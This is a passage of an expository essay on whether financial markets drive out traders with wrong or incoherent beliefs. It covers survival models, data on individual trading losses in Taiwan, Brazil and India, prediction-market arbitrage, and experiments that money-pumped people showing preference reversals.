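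She is the closest to an incoherent trader in these models, because she doesn't update her beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. The proof covers errors of any size but doesn't show how fast she declines. If her errors were 1% rather than 10%, evidence from 1,000 rounds earlier would keep about 95% of its weight, and her loss per round would probably be tiny.

The Bayesian whose hypotheses don't include the truth makes no reasoning errors, but she still loses to an algorithm that needn't hold any beliefs, because its bets move closer to the true odds than hers ever can.

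Exact Bayesians also struggle when the world changes. If a coin favours heads for 1,000 tosses and then starts favouring tails to the same degree, a Bayesian who considers both possibilities will need roughly another 1,000 tosses to change her mind. Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount to every model's probability after each round so that none gets too close to zero. The learner's regret then stays constant if the odds never shift, and grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if they shift a few times. They also suggest running a no-regret algorithm in the background and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian falls too far behind. This protects a trader whose models are all wrong, and rarely causes a mistaken switch when one of them is right.

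All of these results depend on wealth compounding. A trader who loses 2% of her relative wealth each round has less to bet with in the next, so even small differences in accuracy or learning speed eventually shrink her share of wealth toward zero. Auctions and online retail often work differently, because a seller who sets prices slightly badly today may have the same stock and customers tomorrow. Easley and colleagues note that slower learners in such markets may keep earning something every period without risk of being driven out, unless their profits determine how much they can spend later.

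## When do irrational traders survive, and is coherence what markets select for?

Ben can outlast Ada despite his wrong beliefs if he saves enough more than she does. Suppose Ada spends 5% of her wealth each round and bets the other 95%, while Ben spends 2% and bets 98%. She still knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and he still thinks it is fair. Her better bets raise the log of her wealth relative to his by about 0.020 per round on average, but her lower saving reduces it by log(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031. Ben's wealth relative to hers therefore doubles about every 63 rounds. If Ada saves less because she is less patient, she hasn't made a mistake.

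Borovička (2013) points out in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* that a trader can keep up with the others by growing her investments quickly or by saving more. A trader with false beliefs can therefore survive if those beliefs lead her to save more or to take risks that happen to pay well.

### Mistakes that make people save

Blume and Easley construct an example in which two investors buy the same asset every round. It always returns £2 for each pound invested. One investor knows this, while the other, an optimist, expects £3 and never learns. Both save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate investor puts a quarter of her wealth into the asset each round and the optimist puts in three-eighths of his. They earn the same return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers rises by half every round. After ten rounds, her share of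 their combined wealth has fallen from half to under 2%.

In a complete market, she could sell him a claim that pays only if the asset returns £3. He would keep buying these claims, and they would never pay. But nobody trades such a claim here, so his mistake costs him nothing relative to her. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and a real investor who expected £3 and got £2 every time would presumably notice. They also cite work by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay on markets where people can hold only money and one risky asset. In those markets some trader commonly vanishes, but beliefs don't determine which one.

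Economic growth can also protect people with wrong beliefs. Economists measure relative risk aversion by how quickly extra money loses value to someone as she gets richer. At a value of 1, the logarithmic case, a person who is twice as rich values an extra pound half as much. At 2, she values it a quarter as much. People in a growing economy expect to be richer later, which gives them a reason to spend now, and this reason is stronger for those with higher risk aversion. If the economy grows steadily at rate g, a trader's survival index becomes

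s = log β − I − γg,

where γ is her relative risk aversion. With growth of 2% a round, having a γ of 1 instead of 2 makes up for an error about as large as Ben's. Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen in an economy with no risk at all, because γ also governs how willing people are to postpone spending.

Hongjun Yan found in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) that if investors' preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong about economic growth can come to dominate the market. If their preferences are the same, those with wrong beliefs vanish, but selection is "excessively slow" in Yan's calibrations.

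A rough calculation shows why. If share returns have a standard deviation of 16% a year and an investor overestimates the average return by two percentage points, the relative entropy of his beliefs is (0.02/0.16)²/2, or about 0.008 a year. With logarithmic utility, someone who knew the true average would typically need almost 90 years to double her wealth relative to his, and about 280 years to go from half of their combined wealth to nine-tenths.

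In all these models, γ determines both how much a trader dislikes risk and how willing she is to postpone spending. Financial economists often use recursive preferences instead, which allow the two to vary separately. Borovička shows that accurate and inaccurate traders can then coexist for ever. Suppose Ben is down to his last 1% of the wealth. Ada's beliefs determine nearly all prices, so many assets look like bargains to Ben, and he expects a high return. If he is willing enough to postpone spending, he will save more, which can make up for his bad bets. The same would happen to Ada if she were down to 1%.

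This works however wrong Ben is, and for many of the values researchers commonly use to explain asset prices. But risk aversion has to be moderate. If it is very low, the poorer trader makes such volatile bets that one of the two traders eventually vanishes, and it could be either. If it is very high, risky assets pay a large premium, and the more optimistic trader wins because he holds more of them.

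### Extra risk and extra return

Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information as if it were valuable. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) examines whether they can earn more than better-informed investors. Its model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend. Anyone can exchange the first for £1 of goods at any time, so its price never moves. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. Noise traders misjudge its next price by an amount that changes at random. Informed investors know how wrong the noise traders are this period but can't predict how wrong they will be next period, when the informed investors have to sell.

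Suppose gloomy noise traders have pushed the second asset down to 90p. An informed investor thinks it is worth £1, but if the noise traders become gloomier still, she may have to sell at 80p, so she buys only a little and the price stays too low. The noise traders have made a safe asset risky. People want compensation for that risk, which lowers the asset's price and raises its average return. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the asset than informed investors do, so they collect more of that return.

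Noise traders also lose money by buying when other noise traders are buying, and their optimism pushes up the price they pay. De Long and colleagues find that moderately optimistic noise traders can still earn more than rational traders on average, but very optimistic or pessimistic ones can't. Those who earn more also take more risk, and they are worse off in expected utility when it is calculated with the true probabilities.

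Informed investors have even less power to correct prices if they manage other people's money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that clients judge a fund manager by recent results. If a manager bets against a mispricing and it gets worse, clients may withdraw their money just when the bet has become most attractive. The manager then has to sell, which can push the price further from its true value.

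A high average return doesn't ensure survival. A gambler who stakes everything every day can have a high average return and still go broke. De Long and colleagues acknowledged this, and *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) examines survival directly. In its model, noise traders misjudge how much returns vary, take too much risk, and are nearly certain to end up with a large share of the wealth. But the model assumes that they do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that noise traders and informed traders are then not really trading with each other. If noise traders held most of the wealth, prices would reflect their beliefs, and informed traders might be able to profit from that.

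Blume and Easley also reject the argument that a lucky few noise traders will grow rich fast enough for the group to thrive, even if each trader's share of wealth eventually falls. If a million gamblers each stake everything they have every day, with a 2/3 chance of doubling it and a 1/3 chance of losing it, their expected wealth grows by a third a day. An infinitely large group's wealth would grow at that rate, since some gamblers would always still be winning. But with a million gamblers, the chance that anybody has any money left after 50 days is less than one in 600.

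Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found a case in which the lucky few do win, though it too needs infinitely many traders. An urn starts with one red ball and one white one. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so the proportion of red moves around before settling at a level nobody could have predicted. Skilled traders look into the urn before every draw. Each unskilled trader has one fixed belief about the chance of red, and together these beliefs cover every possible value, so some unskilled traders will have guessed where the proportion settles. As a group, the unskilled traders bet as well as the skilled ones. If relative risk aversion is below 1, they also save more, because each expects to do well, and this drives the skilled traders out. Prices still end up right. If the unskilled traders held only a finite number of fixed beliefs,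 none would match the proportion exactly and the skilled traders would win.

### Price effects that outlast the wealth

Prices can also stay wrong after inaccurate traders have lost nearly everything. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) gives an example in which a share pays a single dividend after 400 periods. The expected dividend grows by 12% a period, but a pessimist believes it shrinks by about 1%. By period 100, an accurate trader almost certainly has nearly all the wealth. Yet in many likely outcomes, the share price is still about five times as volatile as it would be if everyone had the same beliefs.

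The pessimist does this by betting on disasters. Money is worth most when people have the least of it, so claims that pay out in a disaster contribute a lot to today's share price, even if the disaster is very unlikely. A trader with little wealth can move the prices of these claims by concentrating on them.

This example depends partly on nobody spending anything until the end. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) let traders spend as they go and use a stricter test of whether a trader affects prices. In their model, traders who differ from the rest only in forecasting worse lose their wealth and their influence on prices, provided either relative risk aversion or the economy's total resources stay within a fixed limit.

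### Copying other traders

People also choose strategies by copying others, which can protect noise traders. De Long and colleagues compare a new investor to a pension fund looking for a money manager. If dividends are uncertain and newcomers copy whichever strategy has recently earned more, noise traders never dwindle to nothing. They do dwindle if newcomers instead copy the strategy that has produced more utility, which takes risk into account. Pension funds can see returns more easily than the risks behind them, so copying based on returns seems at least as realistic.

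In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) gives a simple model of how two groups of traders can coexist. One group follows disciplined rules, and the other relies on emotion, rules of thumb or trends. If x is the disciplined share of the market, the disciplined group grows at the rate a + b(1 − x) − k and the other at c + dx − h, where k and h are their costs. When b and d are positive, each group grows faster when the other is more common. Disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, and the others benefit because disciplined traders keep prices accurate and make it easy to buy and sell.

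Unless the costs differ too much, the market settles at a mixture of the two groups. In Zhang's numerical example (a = c = b = 1, d = 0.6, k = 0.4, h = 0), the disciplined share settles at 37.5%. Algorithms and AI may make disciplined trading cheaper, but even if its cost fell to zero in this example, the disciplined share would rise only to 62.5%. If each group instead makes things worse for the other, one group takes over, and which one can depend on the starting mixture. Zhang suggests that this could happen if many AI traders used similar data and models.

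Zhang assumes these growth rates instead of deriving them from trades and prices, and doesn't test them against data. The assumption that rules of thumb pay better when disciplined traders are common leads almost immediately to coexistence, so it needs evidence. Blume and Easley complained in 2008 that economists often choose equations of this type because game theorists traditionally use them, with little regard for how people in markets learn from one another.

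### Does selection act on coherence?

Ada, Ben and the optimist who expects £3 are all coherent, so a contest between them can show whether accuracy, patience or a taste for risk helps traders survive, but not whether coherence does. Borovička's traders are a partial exception because they have recursive preferences. A person with such preferences may care about when she learns the result of a gamble, even if learning it sooner wouldn't change her plans, and standard expected utility theory doesn't allow for this. But both of his traders have these preferences, so the contest between them doesn't compare someone who follows the standard theory with someone who doesn't.

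A trader's wealth depends on how much she saves and what she buys, whatever her reasons. Blume and Easley compare this to natural selection, which acts on an animal's traits and only indirectly on its genes.

A third trader, Cleo, is incoherent because she values the same claim differently depending on how the betting slip is printed. She puts 61% of her money on heads when heads is listed first and 59% when tails is listed first. She will still take nearly all of Ben's wealth, about as quickly as Ada would, because her bets are much closer to the truth than his. Against Ada she falls behind, but only about as fast as a coherent trader who always bets 59% on heads. Her inconsistency costs her money only because it makes her bets slightly inaccurate.

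Blume and Easley (1992) made the same point in general form by showing that someone with correct beliefs who maximises expected utility can lose everything to someone whose rule no such maximiser would follow. In *Survival of the Fittest on Wall Street*, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2004) simulated competition between fixed portfolio rules, using the actual dividends of companies in the Dow Jones index. Some rules that looked rational did very badly against rules that looked irrational. Outside finance, *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) gives an example in which players who always choose the best reply to the previous round fail to drive out players with a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative would do better whatever everyone else did.

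The best theoretical argument that selection favours coherence is that the winning rule in the 1992 market is coherent. A trader who saves at least as much as anyone else and bets in proportion to the true probabilities never vanishes, and she acts exactly like someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility. If such a trader exists, everyone who lasts as long as she does must eventually bet much as she does. But this process also removes most coherent traders, including those who are impatient, who like risk or who have the wrong beliefs. If no such trader exists, the winner is whoever comes closest to her rule, who may be Cleo.

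Loss aversion is one of two well-known departures from expected utility theory that economists have studied in this way. Loss-averse people judge results as gains or losses from some starting point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so they may choose differently if the same final result is described as a loss instead of a gain. In an early draft, Easley and Yang concluded that if investors differ only in loss aversion, the loss-averse ones will vanish at realistic parameter values. In the published version, *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices* (2015), they explain that loss aversion affects survival mainly through what investors hold. Loss-averse investors vanish if their portfolios are further from a logarithmic investor's than their rivals' portfolios are. Their wealth may shrink slowly, but their influence on prices fades sooner, unlike the pessimist's in Kogan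 and colleagues' example.

The other departure is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from a second urn with an unknown mixture, and would also rather bet on black from the first urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices. Scott Condie studied whether such traders survive in 2008 work that Blume and Easley summarise. His traders consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favourable one.

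Suppose such a trader thinks the chance of heads on Ada's coin is between 50% and 70%, and a claim on heads costs 60p. She won't bet on heads, because the chance might be only 50%, or on tails at 40p, because the chance of tails might be only 30%. She stays out of the market and keeps her money, so she survives without affecting prices.

She can't do this if the economy as a whole is risky, for example because a harvest may fail. Somebody then has to bear the risk, and earns a return for doing so. If the ambiguity-averse trader holds only safe assets, traders with correct beliefs earn that return and their wealth outgrows hers. If she takes on some of the risk, she behaves like someone who is sure of the worst probabilities in her range, and loses wealth just as a coherent pessimist would. Condie found that she vanishes either way, provided the true probabilities lie inside her range.

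This is the clearest case in which selection removes people who break the axioms, but it removes them because they turn down profitable risks or bet as if they had false beliefs, not because anyone uses a money pump on them. In these models everyone trades at the same public prices, so a bookmaker can't buy a claim on heads from Cleo at 59p and sell it back to her at 61p when the market price is 60p. To profit from her inconsistency, a trader would have to deal with her privately and keep her from seeing the prices others offer.

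## How much do real investors and bettors lose, and do the losers leave?

In theory, it may take most of a century for an investor whose forecasts are slightly off to be driven out of the market. Real investors can fall behind much faster, partly because they pay trading costs. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) measured investors' losses in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, using the complete trading records of every investor in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999.

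Individual investors in Taiwan, as a group, lost 3.8 percentage points of return a year by trading, a total equal to 2.2% of the country's GDP. In a market that returned 8% a year, their wealth would halve about every 19 years relative to that of someone who bought and held the market. Commissions and the tax on share sales accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. Another 27% went to the people on the other side of the trades, and the remaining 7% came from moving in and out of the market at bad times. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year.

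Nearly all the individual investors' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price already on offer instead of waiting for a better one. An investor with coherent beliefs can lose this way just by thinking her information is better than it is.

### Day traders

Day traders buy and sell the same share on the same day. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The cross-section of speculator skill*, studied every day trader in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006, about 450,000 people in an average year. Roughly 20% of those who day traded more than about $20,000 of shares in a year made a profit after costs. Some were just lucky, so the study ranked traders by one year's results and looked at how they did the next year. Only the top 4,000 or so, under 1% of day traders, went on to make reliable profits.

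Traders with a record of losses went on to lose about 0.29% a day. On £10,000 of trades that is £29, of which £17 went on commission and tax and £12 to other traders. The top 500 traders earned 0.38% a day after costs. They did best in shares that are hard to value and around earnings announcements, which suggests that they knew more than others or reacted faster. Either advantage can be profitable even if nobody's beliefs are incoherent.

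*Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) followed everyone who began day trading share-index futures in Brazil between 2013 and 2015. Almost 20,000 people started and 1,551 kept going for more than 300 days, according to The Motley Fool's *Tempted by day trading?* (2019). Of those 1,551, 97% lost money and 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage.

The best of them made an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. With results that variable, it would take about 270 trading days, or more than a year, for that average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the best trader in the country needs that long to be confident of having any skill, a beginner can't learn much about their own skill from one good month.

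### Derivatives traders in India

The largest recent figures come from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator. In *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, SEBI researchers Patankar and Rath (2026) examined 7.86 million people who traded futures and options on shares in the year to March 2026, about 90% of all such individual traders. After costs, 87.7% of them lost money. The group as a whole lost ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion), an average of about ₹117,000 each. Among those whose income SEBI knew, about three-quarters declared less than ₹500,000 a year.

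Fees and taxes made up about 27% of the loss, and the rest went to other traders. Bad timing explains little of the loss. Individuals' results in futures rose and fell with the market, but their options trades lost money in almost every quarter. When the main share index rose 9% in the spring of 2025, individuals made ₹21 billion on futures and lost ₹189 billion on options.

A typical option on a share index pays out only if the index has passed a set level by a set date. The buyer pays a premium up front and often gets nothing back. More than half of the trading in Indian index options happens on the day they expire. In *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), the dean of NISM, a training institute that SEBI founded, compares a cheap option to a lottery ticket and argues that people overpay because they give small chances too much weight.

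If that is right, it matters here because someone who knows the odds and still gives small chances extra weight breaks the independence axiom. But buyers who overestimate the chance of a big move, or who enjoy gambling, would lose money in the same way.

Individuals were the only major group to lose money before costs. They lost ₹722 billion, while firms trading with their own money made ₹445 billion and foreign investors made ₹139 billion. Ten firms made about three-quarters of the ₹445 billion. Among both the firms and the foreign investors, traders who used algorithms made nearly all the profits.

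Part of this profit is payment for taking risk. SEBI's companion study of trading behaviour includes a random sample of 5,050 individuals. According to *Win Rate, Capital, Experience*, a forum summary of that study, about 90% of those who only bought options lost money, compared with 44% of those who mostly sold them. But the losing sellers lost ₹5.2 million on average, about 40 times as much as the losing buyers. Only about 100 people in the sample were mainly sellers, so these figures are rough.

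### When prices add up to 97 cents

Prediction markets come closer than account records to showing whether people's probabilities add up. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 45 cents suggests a 45% chance.

Suppose three candidates are running in an election and exactly one will win. Contracts that pay $1 if their candidate wins cost 45, 35 and 17 cents. Anyone who buys one of each pays 97 cents and collects $1 whoever wins. If people will instead pay 48, 38 and 18 cents, a total of $1.04, a trader can bet against all three candidates. Those bets cost 52, 62 and 82 cents, or $1.96 in total, and two of them are certain to pay $1 each, so she collects $2.

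Prices in related markets can also be inconsistent. Suppose a contract on a candidate costs 52 cents and a contract on her party costs 49 cents, although she can't win unless her party does. A trader who bets on the party at 49 cents and against the candidate at 48 cents spends 97 cents and gets back at least $1.

These profits are less certain than they look. The trader has to complete every purchase before the prices move, and fees may exceed the gap. The first set of contracts could pay nothing if an unlisted candidate wins. The trader's money is also tied up until the result is known, and 3 cents on 97 is a poor return if the election is a year away and a savings account pays 4%.

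Still, traders do collect these sure profits. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched the trading records of Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a public blockchain. They found sure profits both within single markets and across related ones, and estimated that traders had taken about $40 million. Traders do act as the bookmaker in the Dutch book argument when prices are public and there is enough money to be made.

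It is harder to say whom he is exploiting. Suppose the three contracts at 45, 35 and 17 cents came from different sellers, who think their candidates have a 40%, 30% and 12% chance of winning, respectively. Each has sold a contract for 5 cents more than he or she thinks it is worth. The sellers disagree with one another, but each one's beliefs about the whole race may add up to 100%. Together they are certain to lose 3 cents, but nobody has made a Dutch book against any one of them.

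A single careless seller could also have offered all three contracts, which would make the loss a Dutch book in the strict sense. The arbitrageur makes the same 3 cents either way, so the $40 million is evidence that incoherent market prices attract people who profit from them, but we can't tell from it how much of the money came from incoherent bettors.

Most losses on prediction markets don't involve a sure profit. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts from Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange, and found that cheap contracts win much less often than their prices imply. People who bought at under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. A 5-cent contract that pays $1 would produce a 60% loss on average if it paid off 2 times in 100. People who bought expensive contracts made small profits on average.

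These prices can be wrong and still coherent. Suppose a bet on an event costs 5 cents and a bet against it costs 95, but the true chance is 2%. A trader who bets against many such events will probably make money, but on each bet she risks 95 cents to win 5.

On Kalshi, makers post offers and takers accept them. Takers lost about 32% on the average contract and makers about 10%, so takers did worse, as in Taiwan. Both groups can have negative average returns because the average gives each percentage return equal weight, whatever the contract's price. In the example above, the person who pays 5 cents loses 3 cents on average, or 60%, while the person who pays 95 cents gains those 3 cents, or about 3%.

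*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Professional market makers risk losing to people with inside knowledge, especially in markets about a single person or company. Yet they earn twice as much per contract in those markets as in others. Bartlett's explanation is that ordinary bettors bet "yes" too often in markets that usually end in "no", and their losses cover the market makers' losses to better-informed traders.

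### Who quits and who keeps trading

Kalshi's public trade data don't identify bettors, so the evidence on who leaves comes from share and derivatives markets. Losing for a while needn't be a mistake. If a few beginners have a valuable skill, it can make sense for a beginner to trade small amounts to find out whether they have it, and to stop if the results are bad.

*Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that day traders in Taiwan who lost money were more likely to quit than those who made it. But people with a history of losses still did 74% of the day trading. If people were trading mainly to learn whether they had skill, most of the trading should come from newcomers and proven winners.

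Many people also leave the Indian market. About 4.6 million people, or 43% of those who traded derivatives in the year to March 2025, didn't trade the following year. Only 2.1 million newcomers arrived, half as many as two years earlier, and the number of traders fell for the first time in a decade. Tighter rules and a higher transaction tax, introduced in late 2024, may explain some of this, though Patankar and Rath don't claim to have shown it.

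Most of the people who left had traded very little. The number who traded less than ₹100,000 in a year fell by about a third, while the number who traded more than ₹100 million rose slightly. People who had traded in earlier years made up 75% of traders in the year to March 2026 and suffered 88% of the losses.

Heavy losers were also unlikely to stop. According to Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose*, SEBI's companion study found that about 88% of traders who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years traded again in the next two. The rate was the same for traders who had made more than ₹1 million, but only 53–55% for those who had won or lost less than ₹100,000. Fewer than one in twenty of the heavy losers then made a profit.

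The same study found that 91% of first-year traders had lost money, compared with 96.5% of those who had traded for four years in a row. The share could rise like this even if their trading never changed, so it doesn't show that experience makes people worse. For example, someone who bets £1 on red on every spin of a European roulette wheel has a 49% chance of being ahead after one spin but only about a 19% chance after 1,000, even though the odds on each spin are the same.

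A fairer test compares new and experienced traders over a single year. In the year to March 2026, 87.8% of new traders and 87.7% of experienced traders lost money, so experience seems to have made little difference. A few people do seem to have skill, since 48% of those who had made more than ₹1 million in the earlier period made a profit again.

Outlook Money also reports that 86–89% of people who quit had lost money in their last quarter, but this is weak evidence that losses drive people out, because 84.6% of all quarters ended in a loss. The size of the losses may matter more, though 88% of the heavy losers came back.

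### Fresh money

Market selection depends on losses compounding, but a trader with a salary can replace what she loses. Suppose she pays ₹100,000 into her account at the start of each year and loses half the balance by the end. Her year-end balance settles at ₹100,000, and she loses ₹100,000 a year for as long as she keeps her job. If she lost 90% instead, her balance would be much smaller, but she would still end up losing ₹100,000 a year. Her share of total wealth may shrink toward zero as other people's investments grow, which economists call vanishing, but her counterparties still collect ₹100,000 a year.

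The Indian records suggest that many people do top up their stakes. NISM reports that the median option buyer's return on capital was minus 114%. SEBI measured capital by peak margin, roughly the most a trader had at stake at one time, so at least half of the buyers lost more than their peak margin. They must have added more money, from savings or new income.

People's shareholdings don't show where the money they lost came from. Among those who had lost more than ₹10 million in the three years to March 2024, the median holding of listed shares two years later was worth ₹138, less than two dollars. SEBI had no data on their wages, property or debts, so some may have been ruined while others may still have had plenty of money.

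Whether the same people keep losing money or new ones replace them makes little difference to the market as a whole. Day trading stayed at about 17% of the volume on Taiwan's stock exchange for 15 years, although most day traders lost money. In India, individuals lost ₹3.85 trillion on derivatives in the five years to March 2026, while their share of trading in index options rose from 33% to 38%.

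## Have people actually been money-pumped?

Experimenters can look for circular preferences, which brokerage records can't show, by asking people about the same options in more than one way. The inconsistency they have studied most is preference reversal, in which someone chooses a safer bet over a riskier one but puts a higher price on the riskier one.

Several experiments have used the same pair of bets. The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Suppose Dora would rather play the safe bet, but says she values it at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader who can hold her to these answers sells her the long shot for $5, gives her the safe bet in exchange for it, and buys the safe bet back for $3. She then owns neither bet and has lost $2.

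### Why people reverse

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between bets like these and, about an hour later, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In the six pairs analysed, 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. These bets were imaginary, but reversals were also common when 14 other students played for cash. In *Preference Reversal*, a review of this research, Braga (2003) reports that Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers using their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

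Many economists doubted that people would reverse their preferences if they had a reason to think carefully. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to discredit the finding as it applied to economics but confirmed it instead. According to Braga, students paid a fixed fee reversed in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, and students playing for real money reversed in 70%.

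Dora's answers suggest a circular preference for the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested for such circles by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money between the prices they had given the two bets. Braga reports that only 10% of the 620 reversals they could test involved circular choices. In about two-thirds, people chose the money over either bet, although they had priced the long shot above it.

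The usual explanation is that people who have to name a price for a bet start from the prize and don't adjust down far enough for the chance of losing. When they choose between two bets, they pay more attention to the odds. Some people do make circular choices. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) reports a systematic pattern of them in an experiment designed to rule out such pricing effects. But if Dora is typical, she would probably refuse a trader who offered her the long shot for $5. To pump her, he would have to make her name her prices and then hold her to them, which is easier in a laboratory than in a shop.

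### Pumping volunteers

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien money-pumped people in a 1985 experiment, which Braga describes in detail. Participants started with $7, chose one bet from each of six pairs and put a price on all twelve bets. The experimenters told them to expect any trade that fitted their answers, but didn't mention a money pump. For every pair in which a participant had reversed, the experimenters then carried out Dora's three trades once, with real money. Everyone then repeated the whole procedure.

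The average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 in the first run to 1.60 in the second, and the average gap between the two prices fell from $3.27 to $1.77. The product of these two averages, a rough measure of how much money each person could lose to a pump, fell by 64%. It fell by 37% in a comparison group that faced no pump, so practice alone probably explains part of the improvement.

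In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu showed 83 people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. Anyone who reversed, meaning their prices didn't match their choice, lost money through the three trades and had to answer again about the same pair until they matched. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. On the third pair, only 1 of the 40 people who had already lost money to the pump reversed, compared with 6 of the 43 who hadn't.

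Braga objects that these participants never got to play the bets, so it made no difference to them which bet they liked. They could protect themselves by naming a higher price for whichever bet they had picked, even if they had picked at random. The experiment is good evidence that people quickly learn to escape an obvious pump, but much weaker evidence that being pumped helps them work out what they want.

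*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) looked at whether the lesson carries over to other decisions. According to the summary in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), people who had faced a pump also became more consistent in imaginary choices that nobody could exploit, including choices about the chance of seeing a grizzly bear. They did so mainly by putting lower prices on long shots.

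But people can learn this without losing any money. Cherry and Shogren later got similar results just by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples. *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (Kim and Hoffman, 2015) found that reversals disappeared if people first watched the bets being played.

### Does ordinary trading make people consistent?

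In most markets, a reversal doesn't directly lose people money, so researchers have also tested whether ordinary trading makes people more consistent. Much of this work concerns a different anomaly. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and the gap is too large for standard theory to explain easily. In a 2003 field experiment with sports-card traders, John List found that the gap was smallest among those with the most trading experience. But experience doesn't remove every inconsistency. In 2002, List had reported that even professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less when it contained more cards.

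In laboratory auctions, the gap between what buyers bid and what sellers ask tends to shrink with repetition, but people may just be copying the last price they saw. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler tested this with coffee mugs in groups of ten. When the second-best offer set the price, buyers bid more over time and sellers asked for less, so the gap narrowed. When the ninth-best offer set the price, buyers bid less and sellers asked for more. The pricing rule shouldn't have reversed the effect of experience if people were learning what a mug was worth to them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found a similar drift towards past prices in a 2003 experiment with lotteries, but the drift was small in a study of sandwiches that might carry food poisoning.

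The same drift can make preference reversals seem to go away. In auctions James Cox and David Grether ran in 1996, 75% of the people who chose the safe bet at first asked more for the long shot, but only 28% did by the fifth auction. But among people who chose the long shot, the share who asked more for the safe bet rose from 8% to 33%. The second-lowest asking price set the market price, which would tend to pull asking prices down, especially for long shots.

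Loomes and colleagues' 2007 experiment avoided this bias by letting the middle offer set the price. In small groups, 175 students bought and sold two bets, repeating each auction six times. One bet offered a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. The average gap between what students asked for the £18 bet and what they would pay for it fell from £1.46 to £0.53. But the number of students whose asking prices contradicted their choice between the bets rose from 59 to 61, and the number whose buying prices did rose from 49 to 53.

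An auction corrects only the mistakes that lead to a trade someone regrets. A student who overvalues the long-shot bet learns its market price and whether she has bought it, but she can't tell from either that she would rather have had the other bet.

### How much could someone take from a grocery shopper?

Shopping records can also reveal conflicting preferences. Suppose tea costs £1 and coffee £2 in January, and a shopper spends £10 on two packs of tea and four of coffee. In February the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on four packs of tea and two of coffee. Each month, she could have bought the other month's basket for £8. Each purchase therefore implies that she prefers the basket she bought to the other one, so no fixed set of preferences explains both.

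Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious such a conflict is by how much money a trader could make from it. If the shopper buys basket x(k) at prices p(k), and the n baskets form a circle, the money pump index is

Σ p(k)·[x(k) − x(k+1)] / Σ p(k)·x(k),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p, and the basket after the last one is the first one again. In the example, she spends £2 more each month than the other basket would have cost, so the index is £4 out of £20, or 20%. A trader could collect the £4 by buying each basket for £8 in the month when she doesn't want it, and selling it to her for £10 in the month when she does.

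Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households, grouped into four-week periods. Of these households, 396 had at least one conflict. But a typical conflict was worth about 6% of what the household spent on food, or roughly $13 a month. The typical household with a conflict had two conflicting pairs of periods out of a possible 325. A trader who had exploited both would have made only about $50 in two years.

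Some of these conflicts may not be real. The records show shelf prices, but shoppers sometimes used coupons, and Echenique and colleagues found that price errors of that size could explain every conflict in the data. Their test for this is lenient, however, and would miss some real conflicts. They also simulated shoppers who divided their spending among products at random, and only three or four households in 494 broke the rule. A shopper can therefore follow the rule without having any preferences.

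A household's tastes may also have changed from month to month. No trader took any of this money. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones would drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market.

### Why real pumps are scarce

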